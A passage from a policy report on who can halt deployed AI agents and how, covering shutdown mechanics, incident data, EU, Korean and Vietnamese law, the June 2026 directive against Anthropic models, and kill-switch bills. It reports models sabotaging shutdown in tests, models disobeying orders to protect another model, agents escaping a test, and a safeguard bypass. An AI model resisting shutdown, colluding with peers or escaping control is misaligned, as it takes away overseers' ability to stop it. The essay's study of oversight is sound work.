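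The provider must therefore decide how much evidence it needs before acting. If it acts on one phone call, a rival could shut down the agency's service by posing as a hotel. If it waits for the agency to confirm the fault, the copies keep rebooking. The agents' own records may not be enough to confirm the fault, since agents can fake them.

### Why a halt should not depend on the agent

The simplest way to stop the copies would be to order each one to stop, but some models have resisted shutdown in tests. Perez cites a study with more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The worst did so in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained the results better than self-preservation did, according to BlueDot's account of an attempt to repeat the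 experiment.

The tests were also artificial. Perez contrasts them with a set of realistic, harmless scenarios, in which the rate of resistance was about 16%. Why agents resist affects how often we should expect resistance, but it matters less to someone designing a way to stop them, because an agent that misunderstands an order to stop also keeps running.

Asking one agent to shut down the others is not reliable either. Fortune (2026) reports on an experiment at two Californian universities in which seven models received a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. The models disobeyed their instructions and acted to protect the other model.

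Agents can also obey the wrong person. In one case Shapira and colleagues documented, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and gave an agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. A stop command therefore needs a signature that proves who sent it.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) is a method for testing agents partway through a task. An agent told to shut down can ask for a check of the sender's signature, and it can stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse. Even if the signature is valid, the task ends only if the agent chooses to obey. In a real system, software outside the agent should check the signature and halt the agent.

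People can stop an agent by cancelling a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, however strongly the model resists, as long as the agent can't reverse these steps. Perez points out that this works because the agent program is conventional software.

### How a sudden halt can do harm

Stopping a machine abruptly can be dangerous. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat and pressure under control, so cutting the power can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to prevent. They have to shut the plant down in a fixed order.

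The travel agency's copies also work in steps. To move a customer, a copy cancels the old room and then books the new one. If the cloud company shuts down the server between the two steps, the customer has no room. The agency could reverse the order, but then a shutdown between the steps would leave the customer paying for two rooms.

Restarting is risky too, because it may be unclear whether the last booking went through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says that repeating an interrupted action is safe only if evidence shows it never happened, doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, or the receiving system discards duplicates. OpenClaw instructs agents to inspect interrupted actions before deciding whether to repeat them, which leaves this judgement to the model.

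*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a paper on a system that generates safety tests for agents, describes an orderly interruption. The agent makes no further changes, holds or cancels its queued operations, saves its progress, reports that it has paused, and waits for explicit permission to resume. This would protect the hotel guests, but only if the agent cooperates.

A sensible compromise is to give the agent a short, fixed time to finish its current step and then cut it off from outside, whether or not it has finished. A minute would be enough for most hotel bookings but far too long for an agent that was emptying bank accounts, so the right delay depends on whether interrupting the agent or letting it continue would do more harm.

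Another difficulty is that output waiting in a buffer can still take effect after software aborts an agent's run, as Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Serving a Revisable World*. Their system at Nvidia gives each version of a run its own permission to publish results, which it can withdraw at once before cleaning up the rest later. When they replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, the system released no outdated output.

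### What no halt undoes

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse a payment or recall an email it has already sent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting the abandoned steps from the model's input doesn't undo file changes or requests already sent. The model's server may also keep traces of those steps in its temporary memory. In 25 of 63 audited cases, such traces changed a later decision that the system was supposed to protect.

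The agency can try to reverse each booking with a second action, such as requesting a refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls such rollback the most demanding form of interruption to support, because the software must save earlier states and know how to offset every action taken since. A hotel may refuse the refund. Reid and colleagues note that a firm can't reverse a commitment to another organisation by itself. It needs the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court, all of which are much slower than the agents.

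It is often easier to delay the point at which an action becomes final. Perez suggests holding transfers before they settle, keeping deleted files recoverable and delaying some messages. Reid and colleagues recommend giving a firm a period to withdraw from its agent's deals.

If the 100 copies each make four bookings an hour and the agency takes three hours to halt them, they will have made 1,200 bookings. With a two-hour hold on each booking, only the 400 from the first hour will be final, and the agency can still cancel the other 800 if it acts quickly. But every genuine customer would also wait two hours for a confirmed room. Perez would therefore require delays only for actions whose possible harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

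### Why nobody can organise a halt across platforms

To stop all 100 copies, somebody would have to get the model's provider, any backup provider, both cloud companies and the owners of 15 private computers to act at about the same time. If the provider refused requests an hour before the cloud companies acted, the programs it cut off would have that hour to switch models, and the copies could then move to other servers.

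Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought operators together to plan how to halt agents across platforms. Other fields have similar measures. Stock exchanges pause trading during a crash, software registries can withdraw a harmful release, and computer emergency teams coordinate responses to cyberattacks. Halting agents would have to work across many companies' systems, and no single operator runs all of them.

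A company that acts first also takes a legal risk. If the first cloud company shuts down 60 programs because of a fault report that turns out to be false, the company may have broken its contract with the travel agency. Reid and colleagues consider it unclear what legal protection an operator would have for such an interruption. Perez adds that none of the forty laws, standards and company policies in a survey obliges firms that help run the same agent to cooperate.

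Companies have sometimes cooperated voluntarily. After the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names brought together antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Agents may be harder for volunteers to stop than Conficker was. None of these companies' customers wanted Conficker, but the travel agency pays for its agent and may depend on it. A cloud company that shuts down the copies before the agency confirms they are a mistake is cutting off a paying customer.

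## Who can order a shutdown today, and who has done so?

A court or regulator may be able to force a reluctant cloud company to cut off a paying customer, but few laws give anyone clear authority to order this for an AI agent. Still, people have halted many kinds of harmful AI systems, and those cases give some idea of who does so in practice.

### The incident record

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI, run by a nonprofit. Perez used it to study how often anything stops a harmful system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each independently classified the same 1,400 incidents. Perez then excluded 187 in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

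In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez counted only stops that interrupted the harm, not withdrawals after it was over. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall in California ran into a small child and then continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop.

The system was stopped in the other 241 incidents. Companies and other private institutions withdrew it in 76 of them, as Microsoft did within a day when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops, including the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. Technical safeguards built into the system, the closest thing to a "kill switch", stopped it in only 32.

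The two models also judged whether anybody could have stopped the system in the 972 cases where nobody did. They judged that a stop was possible, at least in principle, in every case. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing. This was usually the legal authority to require one, but for agentic systems it was usually technology.

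| Type of system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

Because of this reversal, a law that only let a regulator order AI systems to stop would fill most of the gaps in the database but might not work for agents. The operator of a system in the database could usually comply by taking its product offline, whereas a company ordered to stop an agent might have no means of doing so. The law would also have to make companies build those means in advance.

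But the 30 agentic cases show little about networked software, because only six involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles, eight involved robots and one involved some other system. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision, which includes self-driving cars. The study's examples of missing technology are also mostly about noticing danger in time. In a fatal 2016 crash, for example, a Tesla's cameras could not distinguish a white lorry trailer from a bright sky. The travel agency's 100 copies pose a different problem, because companies can already stop 85 of them but nobody can make those companies act together. Six software cases are too few to show which problem is more common.

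Perez's figures also imply that people often don't stop a system when they could. About 32% of the 120 agentic incidents ended in a stop, compared with 18% of the incidents involving non-agentic systems. In 35 of the 82 agentic incidents without a stop, people lacked the authority or the technology to stop the system. In the other 47, somebody could have stopped it but didn't. Those 47 make up 57% of the agentic incidents without a stop, compared with 35% of such incidents across all systems. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff likewise could have stopped the tests but let them continue.

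However, it is hard to say when a stop was "available". A company may be able to switch off its system even though no one has the authority to make it do so, which could be read as either an unused stop or a gap in the law. The two models disagreed about this distinction in 273 of the 972 cases, and Perez settled many of those disagreements with a rule that counted the stop as available.

The study has other limits. The database contains only reported incidents, and systems stopped before they cause harm are less likely to be reported, so the 80% figure probably overstates how often systems go unstopped. The data end in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether anyone could have stopped it. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed the answer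 in five.

Perez also instructed the models to count deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a gap in the law. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases in which legal authority was missing. If the real obstacle is the difficulty of detecting such content, the legal gap is much smaller. That would weaken the contrast between agents and other systems, but technology would still be missing in most of the 35 agentic cases.

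### How few laws reach a running system

Of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping possible. Four of them mainly let authorities suspend a service or end a customer's use of it. In China, for example, regulators can order a company that refuses to correct violations to suspend its chatbot service. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. Other customers can keep using the system.

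Only three of the forty provide a way to stop a running system: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's 2025 law on AI.

No American AI law in the survey authorizes a shutdown order. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report certain serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Neither law lets the office that receives the report halt the model. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe when each company would delay or withhold a model, but they don't commit the company to stopping one that is already running.

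### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must come to a halt in a safe state, but the Act does not define "safe state". Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend their use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. No public authority can use the stop button, and a deployer can suspend only its own use.

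Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the duties would probably not cover the travel agency's agent.

Since 2 August 2026, Articles 79 to 83 of the EU AI Act have given powers to the national authorities that supervise products on the market. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system risky and in breach of the Act can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or recall the system itself. If the measure is justified, Article 81 extends restrictions to the rest of the EU. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the Act, and Article 83 covers formal failings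 such as missing documents.

These articles mainly govern whether a product may be on the market. They can affect a running system because the Act's definition of "recall" includes disabling its use. But the authorities have fewer rules to enforce until the postponed duties for high-risk systems take effect. The deadlines are also long for software. In fifteen working days, or three weeks, the travel agency's 100 copies would make more than 200,000 bookings at four an hour each.

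The July amendments also changed who supervises many agents. They took effect on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. The European Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If OpenAI sells an agent that runs on its own model, the AI Office can use the powers of a national authority against it. A national authority that suspects a breach must refer the case to the AI Office, which may take up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

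Article 93 covers the general-purpose models that agents run on. It lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 since 2 August.

Withdrawing a model is nevertheless a poor way to stop one group of agents. It would cut off every customer to stop the travel agency's 85 copies, and it would not delete the downloadable model on the other 15 machines. The process is also slow by design. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with providers the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and says it may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security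 requests*, the Commission began by asking developers for information, not by restricting a model.

### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has the most direct provision. Under Article 60, which dates from 2020, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, user or provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

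The officials don't have to prove that the company broke a rule, which saves time. But the law only allows the science minister to recommend that companies prepare a shutdown function, so there may be none to activate. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because every central agency holds it and no institution coordinates its use. The power covers only physical danger, so it wouldn't apply if the travel agency's copies cancelled every hotel booking in Seoul.

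Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister, after an investigation, order a company to stop or correct a violation. The law mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement such a shutdown.

Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, divides responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. State agencies can require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act.

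Under Vietnam's law, systems that were already running on 1 March have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the authorities can have them suspended or shut down if they pose a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. Perez considers Vietnam's division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law in the survey. The law would still be difficult to enforce against a foreign company with no staff or assets in Vietnam.

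| Provision | Who can use it | What it can stop | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | A high-risk system | No |
| EU, Article 26(5) | The deployer | Its own use of a high-risk system | No |
| EU, Articles 79 to 83 | National authorities, or the AI Office for many systems | A system's sale and, through a recall, its use | Yes |
| EU, Article 93 | The European Commission | The availability of a general-purpose model | Yes |
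| Korea, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | A system that threatens lives or bodies | Yes |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developers, providers and state agencies | A system involved in a serious incident | Yes |

None of these laws specifically covers the servers that run agents' programs, although earlier examples showed that a halt may fail if those programs keep running. The laws also don't specify who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence. Aviation law is more developed on restarts. When American regulators lifted the grounding of the 737 MAX in 2020, they listed the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

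### Court orders against botnets

The closest precedent for halting agents on many people's machines comes from cases about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled by a hidden operator. In 2010, Microsoft obtained an emergency order from a federal court in Virginia against Waledac, a spam botnet. In response, the company that runs the .com registry switched off 277 web addresses that the operators used to control the infected machines.

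A year later, the US government obtained a court order in Connecticut against Coreflood, a botnet that stole passwords. Officials replaced its command servers with their own and sent the infected computers an instruction to stop running the program. The program restarted whenever a computer rebooted, so the new servers had to keep resending the instruction.

Both cases were brought against "John Does", or unidentified defendants. The university library could therefore seek an order against the operator of the program overloading its catalogue before it had heard of Ruth. The Waledac case also shows that a private company can ask for such an order, and that the order can rely on a business that did nothing wrong but controls a point where the program can be stopped.

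The method works best if the machines depend on a few central servers. The 15 copies on private computers run their own model and need no commands. An agent might also ignore an instruction to stop, whereas Coreflood ran commands from whoever controlled its servers. The precedent fits the Moltbook agents better, because those agents all fetch the same instruction file, and a court could order the site's owner to change it.

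Perez points out that a court cannot act until somebody has noticed the threat, worked out where to interrupt it and applied for an order. Even if a judge signs the order the same day, those steps will already have taken time.

### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used a law written for other purposes to take two AI models offline. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected cyber-defenders on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

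At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

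Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the bypass was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

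The government's account was quite different, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic later tested the Amazon technique on other models, and all of them, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. This suggests the government overreacted, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish its order. The government's letter to Anthropic also gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders have no comparable government evidence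 to check.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter. By the company's own figures, the filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards.

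### Did the government have the authority?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal basis plausible but uncertain. American export rules cover "technology" as well as goods, and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can also send an individual company a letter that immediately requires it to get a licence. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says this was the first time export controls had restricted foreign access to a frontier AI model.

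Export controls fit a physical chip better than a model that people use over the internet. Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, and it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing rules did not clearly cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also expresses doubt that giving someone access to a model releases the technology inside it. No court has settled the question in this case, because Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing.

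Rozenshtein's more serious objection is to what he calls a "standardless export letter". No published rule specified how serious a bypass had to be before the government could act. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the directive and boasted of having thrown the company out of the Pentagon. In those circumstances, even a justified order could look like punishment. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process before officials treat models as things they can switch on and off.

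This criticism holds whichever side was right about the bypass. If it was dangerous, the government had a good reason to act but no agreed test for deciding which other models to stop. If it was minor, the process did not require officials to show their evidence before hundreds of millions of people lost access.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but it also cut off Americans because Anthropic had no technical means of separating them. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises the government for relying on blunt tools and lacking proportionate remedies. That criticism is fair, but a more precise order would also depend on companies building controls that can stop some users, by country, account or type of request, without stopping all of them.

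The directive's broad effects harmed people it was meant to protect. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that cyber-defenders lost access to the models without warning or a transition period. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The directive also withdrew only the models, so agents with a backup model could have kept running. Stopping a harmful group of them would have required further orders to their hosts.

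Around the same time, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, without being ordered to. Perez notes that the delay rested on voluntary agreements between the company and the government, which gave officials no power over a developer that refused.

In the Hugging Face attack a month later, the two companies halted the agents themselves, without a government order.

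## Who should hold the right to shut agents down?

Two companies halted the agents in the Hugging Face attack, but one had launched them and the other could protect only itself. A better choice to hold the shutdown right would be someone who could act quickly, reach copies on other people's machines and understand what the agents were doing. The holder would gain little from letting the agents run and would find it hard to use the power for other purposes. They would also have to answer for halting agents wrongly and for failing to halt them when necessary.

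No candidate meets all of these tests. Suppose somebody hijacks the travel agency's 100 copies and turns them against the computers that run a city's water supply. As before, 85 copies use one developer's hosted model, with 60 on one cloud company's servers and 25 on another's. The other 15 run a downloadable model on private computers.

| Holder | Speed | Reach over copies | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Risk of abuse | Who can hold it to account |
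|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Minutes, once it notices | Its own accounts and servers | Knows the task, perhaps not the copies | High | Low | People it harms, in court |
| Developer | Minutes to hours | Agents using its hosted model | Sees requests, not always their purpose | High | Medium | Mainly its customers |
| Infrastructure provider | Minutes to hours | Programs on its own machines | Sees activity, rarely its purpose | Medium | Medium | Mainly its customers |
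| Attacked party | Minutes, once it notices | Its own systems only | Knows the attack, perhaps not the source | Low | Low, unless it may strike back | Anyone it harms |
| Court | Hours to weeks | Parties within its jurisdiction | Depends on the evidence | Low | Low | Higher courts |
| National emergency authority | Hours, if staff are ready | Companies under national law | Depends on the companies | Political | High | Courts and the legislature |
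| International arrangement | Probably days | Countries that join | Depends on its members | Rivalry between states | Medium | Unclear |

### The seven candidates

The travel agency can cancel its agent's passwords without asking anybody, and nobody disputes its right to do so. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that some companies already secure this right against their suppliers by writing clauses resembling kill switches into contracts with AI vendors. But the agency may not know the copies exist, and it loses business while its agent is off.

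The developer can quickly stop 85 copies by refusing their requests, as Anthropic showed in June when it withdrew two models within hours. The developer's main weakness is that it has a reason to doubt an alarm, because it earns money from the model or needs the results of a test. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says companies are already building emergency brakes, but researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

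Perez points out that a legal duty to stop an agent can also pass from the company that runs it to one less able to stop it. Under the EU's AI Act, a business that puts its own brand on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the system's provider. The company that trained the model and still runs it may then no longer count as the provider.

Cloud companies can shut down the programs that would keep running after an agent lost its model. They know little about a customer's purposes, but they don't need to know much if a water company sends them records of an attack that came from their servers. They hold back because they fear breaking a contract over a false alarm. Legal protection for good-faith shutdowns would help, as long as it didn't cover a cloud company that used a flimsy complaint to get rid of a competitor.

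The water company has the best evidence of harm and the strongest reason to act. It can block the copies from its own network at once, as Hugging Face did, but they can then attack another city. Giving the company a right to strike back would be dangerous because its staff would have to break into the 15 private computers, whose owners have done nothing wrong and may depend on them. American computer-crime law has no general exception for such self-defence, and there is little reason to create one.

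A right to a quick answer would be more useful. The water company should be able to send evidence to a cloud company or a public authority and get a decision, with reasons, within hours. Perez found that under AI laws, shutdown decisions depend almost entirely on what the regulated company knows, and bystanders have hardly any say.

A court is the most independent candidate and can issue orders against unidentified operators. But somebody has to prepare a case first, and the judge has to understand it, which takes time. Courts are therefore better at reviewing or extending an emergency halt than at starting one.

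A national emergency authority could order the developer and both cloud companies to act at the same moment, something none of them can make the others do. It would need a list of contacts at every company, a plan for the order of the steps, and a way to check that each halt had worked. Perez warns that splitting the job among several agencies would make coordination even harder. Executive Order 14409, for example, gives AI security tasks to five American officials and puts none of them in charge.

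An international arrangement could allow copies abroad to be shut down, but governments would first have to agree on what counts as an emergency. It is the slowest option and the hardest to hold to account.

Those closest to the agents should act first, a public authority should compel them if they don't, and a court should review what the authority did. American lawmakers have so far concentrated on the authority and the court.

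### SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Some operators of large computing clusters would have had a similar duty. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes it as the most direct attempt to legislate a kill switch that governments could access. That is slightly misleading, because the companies would have kept the controls and the state would have had to go to court to force a shutdown.

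Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The experiments on cheap household devices have strengthened this objection. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) links to a report that Newsom has since set a deadline of 16 November for a study of a kill switch for frontier AI.

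The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would go further by letting a federal official order a halt. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from his office.

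The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that run an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
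- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The secretary could order any of these, or another proportionate step, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A "loss-of-control scenario" also counts, such as a system gaining access to its own weights without permission, so the secretary could act before anyone died.

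After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then check. A company that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The maximum would soon ruin a company that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, but one that earns $100 million a day might prefer to pay it rather than comply.

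The power to suspend one account or pattern of use is the Act's best feature, because it could prevent a repeat of June's worldwide shutdown. The secretary could order the developer to suspend only the travel agency's account, and the developer would need to have the means ready.

But the order would leave all 100 agent programs running, and those with a backup model could resume the attack. A Reed Smith partner told TechTarget that few companies will reach the revenue threshold, which should reassure ordinary deployers. It also means a cloud company would be covered only if it ran such a model itself, and a developer with a dangerous model but few sales would be exempt.

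The Act may not cover the kind of incident that drew attention to it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* says this excludes the scenarios that prompted lawmakers to act. But a draft with this exemption is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The government could argue that an attack on a real company is no longer part of a test, but Congress should say so explicitly.

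At the other extreme, the Act defines loss of control broadly enough to include a system that pursues any goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that could cover a shopping agent that looks for the wrong product. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that proposals for kill switches leave it unclear who may use them, what they shut off and when. The Act specifies the "who" well and the "what" fairly well, but it is too vague about the "when".

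### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has argued since June that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous deployments, with protections against overreach (Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would leave the decision to a judge.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Rijo reports that the court, in Washington, could suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

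Anthropic's draft bill would bar every other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic's motive is easy to understand, since it lost two models in June after a series of hurried calls with officials.

Critics think the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to the outside evaluators who assess the models. The judge would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of letting the model run.

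The evaluators are another weakness. Developers could pay them, and evaluators could certify themselves. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the main rival bill, would require evaluators to have a licence. Even an evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says OpenAI's agents moved around the internet unchecked for four days, so a report at the deadline would have left one day for the court case.

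Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He also said the court should act quickly in an emergency, and that the standard shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Anthropic plans to revise the parts that override state laws, partly to clarify that states could still regulate a company's ability to shut down its model.

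Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the halt should come before any argument about it. American workplace-safety law already lets a judge issue a temporary order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz considers this the minimum for AI, where some mistakes may be irreversible.

Anthropic is right to want an independent check, but its draft requires the check too early. It is reasonable to make the government persuade a judge before it keeps a model offline for 45 days, but much less reasonable to require this before the government can interrupt an attack on a water supply for one night.

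### Perez's proposals

Both bills mainly target developers. Perez would instead require whoever controls a point where agents can be stopped to maintain a way of stopping them there, and to use it when ordered to. If necessary to avert serious, imminent harm, an agency could order cloud companies, model hosts and operators of the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt specified activity. Software outside the agent would check that the sender was authorized to give the order.

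In the water attack, the agency could send one order to the developer and both cloud companies, naming the accounts and the time. That would stop 85 copies and their programs. The 15 copies on private computers would remain, and reaching them might take a court order like those used against botnets.

Perez would also require a shutdown plan before an agent starts, agreed to by every company whose help would be needed to stop it. This is probably the hardest part to put into practice. An agent can start using new tools while it runs, so nobody can list all of those companies in advance. A standing duty on large hosts to respond to genuine shutdown orders would be easier to enforce.

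| Proposal | Who decides | What has to be shown | Who must act | How long the halt lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Large commercial developers | No set limit |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court in Washington | An imminent catastrophic risk | The model's developer | 45 days at first |
| Perez | The agency that oversees AI | Serious, imminent harm | Cloud companies, model hosts and tool gateways | A short period, unless renewed |

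An authority needs evidence to use any of these powers well. The developer usually knows the most about a model and has the most to lose from a halt. The EU's AI Act worsens this problem by requiring deployers to report a serious incident to the provider before they inform the authorities. Perez proposes that deployers report to both at once and have access to the provider's testing records. If a deployer presented credible evidence, the authority would have to decide within a fixed period and give its reasons.

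Outside evaluators would also gain enforceable rights to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees and a right to publish. That is an improvement, but the arrangement depends on contracts that the company being evaluated helps to write.

Perez assumes that some attempts to halt agents will fail. Physical equipment that an agent operates would therefore need a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password. Hospitals, banks and utilities would need to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. People could keep copies of their medical and financial records where no agent could reach them.

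These backups are less ambitious than an emergency authority, but they may do more good in the first hour of an attack. If the water company's staff can run the pumps by hand, the city still has water while others work out whose agents are attacking.

### Three objections to a kill switch

One objection is that attackers will try to use the switch themselves. CyberScoop compares the AI Kill Switch Act to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that America's National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. Within a year, researchers found a serious flaw in it. CyberScoop argues that the Act would likewise require companies to build a weakness into systems the whole economy depends on.

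The Act is less like the Clipper Chip than the comparison suggests. The chip gave the government a technical way into people's communications, while the Act would let an official send an order to a company. Developers can already close accounts and take models offline, so the Act would mostly regulate existing controls.

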